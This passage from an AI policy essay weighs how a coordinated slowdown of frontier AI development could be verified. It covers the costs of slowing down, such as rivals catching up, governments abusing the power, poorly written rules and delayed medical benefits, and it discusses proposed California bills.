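If the lead gained by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down is worth nine times the penalty, inspectors have to catch cheats more than 90% of the time to deter them. Heavier penalties would lower that figure. A game-theory study by researchers at MIT and Columbia, described in Import AI (2026), found that rival AI companies could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency.

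In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown in AI development. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could speed up a joint response, but neither country can use it to verify that the other has stopped a training run.

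Even a well-verified pause would mostly cover large data centres. If Byrnes is right, people could continue the most dangerous research on a few chips while the large companies complied with the pause.

### What slowing down could cost

Anthropic's worry that the least cautious developers would catch up applies to laws as well as to voluntary pauses, and many people in Washington have China in mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American rules would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. That is true of progress that depends on copying. But the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind, so American companies could lose their lead during a year's slowdown if their rivals can do much of the research themselves.

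Governments could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that restrains every company except a favourite. A limit on growth would be especially easy to abuse, because officials would have to choose among benchmarks that produce very different results. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, though appeals take time.

Badly designed rules could do harm even if nobody abuses them. Early in 2026, Ball opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that policymakers could write good ones and thought that trying would probably make safety worse. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a year ago he would have opposed a bill like SB 27 because he would have feared that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

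Delay can also do direct harm. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so people who would have lived could die during a long pause. A 14-day wait postpones such benefits by at most about two weeks for each generation of models. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, which could postpone them for as long as it lasted. Supporters of the moratorium therefore need much stronger evidence that the extra time would make AI safer.
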